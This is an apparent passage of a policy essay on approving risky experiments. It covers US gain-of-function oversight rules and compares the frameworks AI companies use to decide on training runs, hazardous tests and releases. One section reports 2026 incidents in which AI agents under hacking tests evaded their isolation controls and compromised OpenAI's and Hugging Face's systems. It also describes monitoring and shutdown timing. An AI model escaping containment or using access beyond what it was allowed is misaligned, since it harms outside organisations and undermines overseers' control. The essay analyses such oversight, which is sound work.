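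GAO had already recommended in 2023 that HHS adopt standard terms, so that staff would pick out proposals consistently, and that it tell the public who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria. GAO also repeated an earlier call for one federal body to assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on potential pandemic pathogens. None of this had happened by December 2025.

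Wolinetz (2024) defended the system in testimony to the Senate, calling it imperfect but arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world, and said that each policy had taken years of work with experts. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules on misuse with those on pandemic pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had disputed Fouchier's risk estimate, gave the policy an A minus. He liked its clearer wording but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

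In Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, President Trump told the White House science office to write a stricter policy and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until it was ready. NIH began suspending projects in June. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 40 projects were suspended, about half of which concerned tuberculosis.

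### The Boston University dispute

A review that starts with a referral depends on agreement about who must be told. In October 2022, NIH and Boston University disagreed about this after scientists at the university altered the Covid virus and infected mice with it. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that NIH rebuked the university for not asking the government's permission. The university replied that it had no duty to tell the agency because its biosafety committee had approved the work and it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had supported some of the tools.

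The altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original, so the headlines were wrong. Whether the university should have asked for review is a separate question, because reviewers have to judge an experiment before anyone knows the result. The dispute was as much about funding as about biology, since federal reviewers might never hear of a privately funded experiment that is just as dangerous.

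The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was revising its recommendations for the rules at the time. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that a draft would have extended reviews to pathogens with low death rates, because a disease like Covid can kill many people by infecting so many, even if it kills only a small share of them. Lipsitch thought the draft made important advances but left a lot out.

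### Why a missed referral can matter more than the vote

Suppose institutions refer a share r of unsafe experiments to an outside board, and the board approves a share b of the unsafe experiments it sees. The ones that nobody refers go ahead. The share of all unsafe experiments that run is then

(1 − r) + r × b.

The table uses the committee of seven, without a shared blind spot, as the board.

| Approvals required | Half of unsafe experiments referred | 80% referred | 95% referred | All referred |
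|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 56% | 30% | 17% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 7 | 51% | 22% | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| 6 of 7 | 50% | 20% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 50% | 20% | 5.0% | 0.02% |

When institutions refer only half of unsafe experiments to the board, 56% of all unsafe experiments run under majority rule, and 50% run if approval must be unanimous. Keeping majority rule and raising referrals to 80% lowers the share to 30%. No voting rule can stop the experiments that institutions don't refer, because the board never sees them. The voting rule becomes important once institutions refer nearly all unsafe experiments.

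A real proposal that nobody refers to the board still goes through the ordinary checks, which in many cases include a biosafety committee, so the true figures would be lower. The comparison holds as long as those checks often miss what the board would have caught.

Referring more experiments has a cost. Imagine 1,000 proposals, ten of them unsafe, and a board that requires five votes.

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
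|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals referred | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Safe proposals referred | 20 of 990 | 198 of 990 |
| Unsafe experiments that run | about 5.1 | about 1.3 |
| Safe experiments that the board refuses | about 7 | about 70 |

The broad definition stops about four more unsafe experiments but also blocks about 63 more safe ones. It is worth using if the harm from an unsafe experiment is more than about 16 times the benefit of a safe one, which is a low threshold when the harm could be a pandemic. However, the board would have to review 207 proposals instead of 25, and might judge each one less carefully.

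### The policy of July 2026

The White House policy of 20 July 2026 uses a very broad definition. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it replaces rules built around a limited list of pathogens with rules about what the research could lead to. It bans federal support for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, if the research could also seriously harm society:

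- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist drugs or escape detection;
- making it more stable or better at spreading;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent.

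A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" have one of these results. Agencies may fund it after an outside review to make sure it doesn't belong in the banned category. Purely computational work is mostly outside the ban.

A proposal for federal money goes through these steps.

1. The lead scientist decides whether the work is banned, potentially dangerous or neither, and attests to this in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
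2. If the work may be dangerous, the scientist and the institution's review entity write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. This entity has at least five members, who must know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals that it may fund and looks for dangerous work that others have missed. For potentially dangerous work, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the research out of the banned category.
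4. A single body, the independent third-party review body, examines these documents for all agencies. It should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days if the work is urgent for national security or a declared health or farming emergency.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's review entity checks the safety plan at least once a year. A scientist whose work may have entered the banned category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

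A scientist or institution that breaks the United States government's rules, for example by making a false attestation, can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy narrows the gap that the Boston University case exposed. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must now check all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report each year any privately funded research that is dangerous or potentially dangerous. A yearly report may still reach the agency after the experiment is over. The ban itself covers only federal support, and the government says stopping all such research would need new legislation.

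An institutional biosafety committee must include at least two local people from outside the institution, but the new policy only encourages institutions to put members of the local community on the review entity. The entity also helps the scientist write the risk assessment, so it partly judges its own work.

#### Auditing the negative attestations

The third-party body may randomly audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous. This is the policy's most useful safeguard against missed referrals, because P3CO reviewers saw only what NIH sent them.

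Under the narrow definition in the example above, scientists make about 975 negative attestations, and five are wrong. An audit of a quarter of them would cover about 244 and include one or two of the five on average. There is a 24% chance that it would include none of the five, so even auditors who never make a mistake could find no errors. The error rate would look reassuring, at about 0.5%, although scientists had missed half of the unsafe experiments. Auditors should therefore compare the errors they find with the number of dangerous proposals that scientists referred, not with the total number of attestations.

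The policy permits these audits but does not require them, and 25% is a maximum. It also doesn't require an audit to come before the experiment starts. A later audit can deter careless attestations and show how many referrals institutions miss, but it may come too late to prevent an accident.

#### The missing charter

The policy does not set a voting rule for the third-party body. Its members must write a charter, procedures and criteria, so they could require a majority, unanimity or something in between. The members must include officials as well as experts, in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. The body must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

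Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body, but by early December they did not appear to have announced its members or published a charter. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists that suspended projects would stay suspended until the agencies had issued guidance and the review body existed. The delay therefore keeps all of those projects suspended, including any that the body would have approved.

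The body's independence is also uncertain. The United States Government promises rigorous and impartial evaluation by a "public-facing" body, but the agencies that fund the research set it up. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks who chooses the committee's members, which is still an open question. She also asks what gap another committee would fill. One possibility is that a body that can audit negative attestations could find out whether four referrals in seven years was too few.

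In response to Osterholm's complaint, the charter could let any member of the body call a witness and require the agency to present every option it has considered, including those it rejected. The body should also publish its vote counts and the minority's reasons, as NSABB did in 2012, because an agency head who hears only that the body recommends approval cannot tell whether the vote was unanimous or 12–6. The policy requires an annual public report on the body's recommendations, but not a record of how members voted.

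### A ban or case-by-case review

Supporters of the ban want a rule that does not depend on reviewers' judgement. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. The government also says the ban replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". A clear ban would stop repeated requests from wearing reviewers down and small exceptions from gradually making dangerous work seem normal.

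The case for a ban depends on doubts about the reviewers as well as on the size of the possible disaster. In the example of the committee of seven, a ban is worth zero, the same as refusing every experiment. If the possible loss is 10,000 times the gain, a ban is better than review, because even a unanimous yes is too weak to justify the experiment. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain and the members judge independently, review under the six-vote rule is slightly better than a ban, at +0.12. But if the members share a blind spot in one case in ten, the six-vote rule is worth about −4.8, and no other voting rule is worth more than zero.

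The decision also depends on the benefits, and experts disagree about those. GAO interviewed eight specialists. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them called the advances incremental. Four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. One supporter said scientists had used such methods to grow the Covid virus quickly and test whether a vaccine worked. One critic said that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear in nature. GAO chose these experts for their range of views, so the even split doesn't show what the whole field thinks.

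None of the publications that GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research. One of the eight experts was convinced that Covid had, and another thought either a laboratory accident or a natural origin was possible. A short record without a confirmed disaster is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the shuttle's early flights.

The strongest objection to the policy is its unclear boundary. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' society, calls the difference between banned and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. A scientist has to decide whether a result is a "substantial risk" or something that "could potentially" happen, and the government gives no number for either. Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter rules for more than a decade, said agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according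 to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The ban is also less absolute than it looks. A footnote to the definition tells people to weigh a project's possible contribution to drugs and vaccines against the harm it could do. Someone must therefore make the kind of judgement a ban is supposed to avoid before knowing whether the ban applies. Under the policy, the scientist who wants to do the experiment makes this judgement first.

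Vague wording and high penalties together could stop harmless work. Suppose losing federal funding would hurt a scientist 20 times as much as declaring her project harmless would help her. By the threshold formula, she should declare it harmless only if the chance that officials will later find her in breach is below about 5%. If she can't tell how officials will read the definition, she may put the chance above 5% even for a safe project, and then refer it to the board or drop it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease, according to 虎嗅网. The suspended tuberculosis projects make her worry about the policy's effects more plausible, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, but they don't show what officials intended.

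Case-by-case review can consider such differences. Lipsitch and two colleagues supported the 2024 policy on these grounds. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they thought it would set concrete rules on whether, and under what conditions, the riskiest work could go ahead. They also considered the existing restrictions insufficient. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe, instead of taking the risk of prohibiting it. Better facilities would reduce accidents but do little to stop someone else from using the published results, the danger that worried NSABB in 2011.

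Some options fall between a ban and review of every project. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* mentions restricting such work to laboratories that meet prescribed standards, and developing safer ways to study how viruses become dangerous. Two congressional bills from March 2025 would give an independent board the power to approve federal funding, making outside review binding instead of advisory.

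The government could make any of these systems easier to follow by publishing past decisions. *Fauci hearing fact-check* (Gounder, 2026) reports that officials rewrote the definition of gain-of-function research six times in 13 years, so scientists have had little time to learn what each version meant in practice. In its 2026 report, GAO asked HHS to tell the public how its risk reviews turned out and what scientists did to reduce the risks. Even short accounts of a few approved and refused projects, with security details removed, would help scientists judge their own proposals before signing the attestation.

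## How AI companies decide

An AI company usually needs only its own approval to train a more capable model or to test how well a model can attack computer systems. By contrast, American scientists who want federal money for potentially dangerous virus research now need a review by people outside their institution.

For each new model, a company decides separately whether to run the training and any hazardous tests, whether to let its staff use the model, and whether to release it. Harm is possible well before release, because the model may already be running programs and using other software during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

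### Which decisions the frameworks cover

A company's safety framework is its published rules on which model risks it tests for, what it does about them and who decides. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It described three early ones that set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Current frameworks still cover release much better than the two earlier decisions. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

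| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | safeguards during development for "Critical" models; early review if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk | the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions |
| Hazardous test | no separate approval step | no separate approval step |
| Internal use | review of agents that substantially extend what AI can do | published analysis of models that pose significantly greater risks |
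| Release | review of every frontier model | published analysis of models that are significantly more capable |

OpenAI calls a capability Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of severe harm. Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis of an internal model after determining that the model poses a greater risk. Staff may therefore have used the model for weeks before outsiders learn of the danger.

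OpenAI's framework names the person who decides whether to release a model, but not who decides whether to run the tests that inform that decision. This is a serious gap. OpenAI wants its testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, and to give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker might do the same. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it also makes the test more dangerous.

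### Who assesses, advises and decides

The next table adds Google DeepMind and Microsoft, using the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | staff | staff | staff | staff, with outside experts where appropriate |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | other staff and usually trusted outsiders | internal councils | staff who write a recommendation |
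| Who decides | the chief executive or a person he or she names | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | an "appropriate" governance body | the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Who can override | the board | the board and a trust must approve some reports | unclear | the board oversees the process |
| Do outsiders see the evidence? | if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | required in some cases | in some tests | where appropriate |
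| Is there a record of dissent? | the group's reasoning, but not necessarily minority views | staff feedback goes to the executives, board and trust | no procedure given | staff can report concerns anonymously |
| Voting rule | none given | none given | none given | none given |

Even when a single executive makes the decision, the executive's advisers need a voting rule. In the running example, a 4–3 vote in favour gives odds of 44 to 1 that the experiment is safe, and a 6–1 vote gives odds of 1,314 to 1. An executive who hears only that the advisers were in favour cannot tell these two results apart.

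Anthropic's rule comes closest to requiring unanimity, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. Both read the same Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, so one flawed analysis could mislead them both.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must also both approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

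Outside reviewers are mostly brought in late. Anthropic must get an external review only when a model comes close to automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report after the two executives have approved it, at about the same time as the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the external review before the board reviews the report.

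The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has no identifiable internal body that can clearly halt a release independently of the executives. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for its index.

None of these companies publishes a numerical threshold like the committee of seven's 0.99%. OpenAI's advisers must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, is more specific about what counts as such harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also describes a good way to treat a poorly understood risk, which is to assume that a model has crossed a danger threshold when this can't be ruled out. OpenAI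 has sometimes done this. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's framework describes its advisory body in unusual detail. A model that might be dangerous goes through these steps before release.

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
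2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can also ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests better ones.
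5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

The company's leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. A chair could therefore submit a recommendation that most members oppose.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group does make the final decision. This power is easy to overlook, but it can be important. In the example of missed referrals to an outside board, which cases reached the board mattered more than how it voted.

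OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which the company says has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This check is useful for a release, because a company can withdraw a product, but much less useful for a hazardous test, which may do harm before the board hears of it.

#### Should executives be able to override it?

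The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group. Executives are under pressure over revenue and competition, and they may give in to it as Thiokol's managers gave in to NASA.

Suppose the committee of seven advises an executive under the five-vote rule, and the executive overrides one in ten of its refusals regardless of the evidence. The share of unsafe experiments that are run rises from 2.9% to 12.6%, and the value of the procedure falls from +0.47 to +0.02. This is as damaging as a blind spot that all seven members share in one case in ten.

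There is a reasonable case for leaving one person in charge. A group that looks only at risks may undervalue the benefits of going ahead, and if it can block an experiment by never reaching a decision, nobody is responsible for the delay. A single decision-maker can act quickly in an emergency and has to answer for the result. NASA's administrator, for example, publicly explained his reasons for launching *Discovery* against the votes of his chief engineer and head of safety.

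An executive may also know something the advisers don't. If she judges the experiment independently and is right 70% of the time, as each adviser is, she should overrule a refusal only when four of the seven advisers approved and she agrees with them. The odds of safety are then 103 to 1, barely above the 100 to 1 she needs. Overruling in these cases adds only 0.005 to the value of the procedure. If she is right 90% of the time, the power to overrule adds about 0.15. So the power is worth having only if the executive is a much better judge than her advisers and knows how they voted.

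A one-way rule would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements. The executive could refuse anything the group approved, but would need the board's consent to run something the group opposed. To prevent stalling, the board would decide if the group missed a deadline. The board should also appoint the group's members, because their votes would do little to constrain an executive who could replace them every year.

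*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a new version of the framework in August 2026. The new version could change the group's powers.

### Tests that reached outside systems

In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had left test environments and affected other organisations. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal tests of hacking ability, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. It says they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

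eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A vote on the test would probably not have helped if the voters had also underestimated it. Someone assigned to argue against the test might have asked what would happen if the model was more capable than expected, which is a real possibility in any test of a new model's abilities.

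#### What OpenAI changed

By August OpenAI also had evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company made these changes over the next three months:

- It paused reinforcement learning for models intended for release for about two weeks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that it also put its largest planned training run on hold.
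- It required continuous monitoring of reinforcement learning for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The monitoring software checks every token, or piece of text, that the model processes.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it announced that Astra was its first model with Critical hacking ability and therefore needed stronger safeguards.
- In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It eventually wants these to be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.
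- In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and release.

Most of these changes affect how OpenAI contains and stops a run. The safety documents come closest to a new approval step, but they will work as one only if someone can refuse a run because its document is weak. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision to slow down. It also reports that responsibility for biological and hacking risks had passed to different people, leaving no single team with an overview of all the risks. OpenAI disputes the report.

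The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs. Even if that made the run 20% less valuable, monitoring would be worthwhile if the possible loss were 100 times the gain and monitoring cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Speed may be the weaker part of the system. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that staff can then stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Nearly all of the delay is in noticing the problem, and an agent can do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. This removes the wait for a human decision, but only for escapes that the monitoring can detect.

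A stopping rule must also specify who may restart the work. In an earlier case, OpenAI withdrew an internal model that worked on very long tasks after it misbehaved, then restored limited access with a new monitor. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the case and can let the model continue. The user probably understands the task best, but also wants it finished. For a hazardous test, someone outside the project should decide whether to restart.

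### Whether EU law covers a test

The European Union's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their providers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents, possibly that month. Some lawyers object that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

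The exemption covers research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The companies' best argument is that this includes testing an unreleased model inside a laboratory. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident is outside the laboratory, but not as part of a planned trial.

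Supporters of a broader reading can point to another requirement in the Act, that companies providing the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks from the development of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would add little if these duties started only at release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and a company could reply that the duties cover development only for models it later sells.

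In its legal framework, OpenAI defines serious risk to include harm from developing a model, but it applies its assessment process to models it has released and to some internal uses. A test on an unreleased model could therefore fall outside that process, even if the test might cause harm that the definition covers.

The broader reading makes more sense as safety policy, because an escaped agent can do the same damage whether or not its model is on sale. It is less clear whether it is the correct reading of the law. A company that used a model already on the market would find the exemption much harder to invoke, so the investigators need to establish which models were involved in each incident. Other EU law still applies to exempt research.

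### The 2026 resignations

Several people who worked on safety left AI companies in 2026 and criticised them publicly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Speaking for himself, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% risk of extinction within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk. His answer did not settle whether Anthropic was acting responsibly.

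David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. His job gave him a good view of the evidence behind release decisions, so his criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's. OpenAI's August pause supports its claim that it sometimes slows down, though the pause came after an agent had escaped.

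A resignation is weak evidence about a company's dissent channels. The employee may have raised an objection that managers ignored, or one that they considered carefully and rejected, or may never have used the channel because they expected nothing to come of it. Outsiders could tell these cases apart if companies published how many objections they received, how many changed a decision and how long the answers took.

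The companies' published channels also suit some complaints better than others. OpenAI invites employees to report possible violations of its framework or concerns about how the company carries it out. Anthropic has a similar process for breaches of its policy. Staff can report anonymously and choose between recipients, and they can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. In February 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

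But someone can believe that a company is taking unacceptable risks while fully following its own rules, and Coxon's criticism was at least partly of this kind. Such an objection does not belong in a violation report. It fits better in the staff feedback that Anthropic collects on each Risk Report, because that feedback goes to the executives, the board and the Trust. Anthropic's policy does not require the executives to answer each objection in writing, whereas NASA's managers must do so when they overrule a formal dissent.

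Resignations can also make the next decision worse. Suppose two members of the committee of seven leave and the company replaces them with people who approve everything. Under the five-vote rule, the company then runs 16% of unsafe experiments instead of 2.9%, and the value of the procedure falls from +0.47 to −0.02. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). People who follow that advice may do more good by warning the public than they did inside the company, but the company loses people who were likely to vote no.

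### Auditors and ethics boards

#### Internal audit

An internal auditor checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board instead of the executives who run them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that senior managers can gain control of the auditors, and that auditors help only if they can recognise bad practice. Microsoft's 2025 framework provides for internal audit. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

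Auditors are most useful when a company breaks a clear rule. The Hugging Face case was harder because OpenAI had misjudged which model needed monitoring. An auditor who checked only whether staff had monitored every listed model could have found nothing wrong. A better auditor would also have asked how OpenAI chose which models to list and who had checked the estimates of their abilities.

#### Ethics boards with binding votes

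In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board, including who sits on it, how it votes and whether its decisions bind the company. A company can accept binding decisions from outsiders. Meta, for example, has agreed to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. However, reversing a decision about a single post costs Meta far less than cancelling a training run would.

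In 2022, the advisory ethics board of Axon, a police-equipment company, voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting, the chief executive announced plans to develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The pause suggests that advisory board members have some power if they are willing to resign publicly, though they can use it only once. A binding vote would have stopped the plan without any resignations.

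An AI company may run too many tests for its board to vote on each, so it could sort them by danger, as biosafety rules do with experiments. Staff could approve routine tests, and the board would vote on those that combine reduced safeguards, strong hacking ability and a possible route to outside systems. Tests that could do more damage should need more votes, as in the committee of seven. Any one of several teams should be able to stop a test in an emergency, but restarting it should require a vote.

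#### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can look for errors that everyone inside the company shares, but only with access to information the company keeps private. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors examine a system for a limited time at the lowest level, and at the highest they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if someone tries to deceive them.

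Grades would let the public tell a brief inspection from a thorough one, and would show how little a brief one can reveal about hazardous tests. Suppose a company runs 200 such tests a year and its staff wrongly approve five of them. Auditors who examine 20 tests chosen at random have only about a 41% chance of seeing any of the five, and may see them only after the tests are over. An auditor meant to prevent accidents needs continuous access and a chance to object before a test starts.

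Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release, and it has begun to give outsiders more access. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure place to work on site, conversations with employees, a process for settling disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who can talk to staff may hear doubts that never reach a written report. However, they can only advise unless OpenAI also agrees not to run certain tests if they object.

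#### The White House accord

In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Microsoft, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

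The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Auditors hired on time will therefore start without a common standard, and each company may shape its auditor's task until then. An internal safety team's role could likewise range from being able to refuse a test to writing reports after it.

The standards could fix much of this by requiring companies to record, for every hazardous test, who approved it, what the approvers thought could go wrong, how the advisers voted and what any dissenter said. Auditors could then check the approvals against what happened, including for tests that ended without an incident.

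## When another group can run the experiment anyway

A committee's refusal binds only its own institution. If four other laboratories have the same equipment and one of them judges the danger to be smaller and runs the experiment, everyone bears the risk. This can happen even if all five laboratories want only to do good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning parties can take it alone.

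"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example from 1859, when Australia had almost no wild rabbits. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the risk grows with the number of groups

Let V be the true value of running an experiment, which is negative if the experiment does more harm than good. Each of N groups estimates V with a random error d and runs the experiment if its estimate, V + d, is above zero. A group therefore runs it when d is greater than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, a group refuses with probability F(−V). When the groups' errors are independent, all N refuse with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one runs the experiment is

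P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and V = −1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single group runs this harmful experiment 16% of the time. With five groups, at least one runs it 58% of the time, and with twenty, 97% of the time. None of the groups is biased, but the most optimistic one determines whether the experiment happens, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of groups. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

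The formula overstates the danger if the groups share some of their errors, because there are then fewer separate chances for one of them to be too optimistic. If half the variance of each group's error comes from a source they all share, such as the same published data, the figure for five groups falls from 58% to about 41%.

A policy that is sensible for one laboratory can be harmful when several follow it. Suppose the seven committee members in the running example each have their own laboratory, and that a safe run gains 1 and an unsafe run loses 40. After one favourable judgement, the odds that the experiment is safe are 44 to 1, so a laboratory with no rivals should go ahead whenever its judgement is favourable. This policy gains 0.07 on average. If two laboratories follow it independently, the average falls to −0.16. If all seven do, it falls to −0.89, because 92% of unsafe experiments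 are approved by at least one laboratory.

### Three remedies, and the same problem with a veto

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each group should reduce its chance of acting alone by enough to remove the bias. Groups can do this by sharing what they know, discounting their own optimism, or deferring to a vote or an institution. The table shows how five groups would do under several arrangements, with the same normally distributed errors.

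| How the five groups decide | Harmful experiment (V = −1) runs | Beneficial experiment (V = +1) runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| One group decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Every group must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

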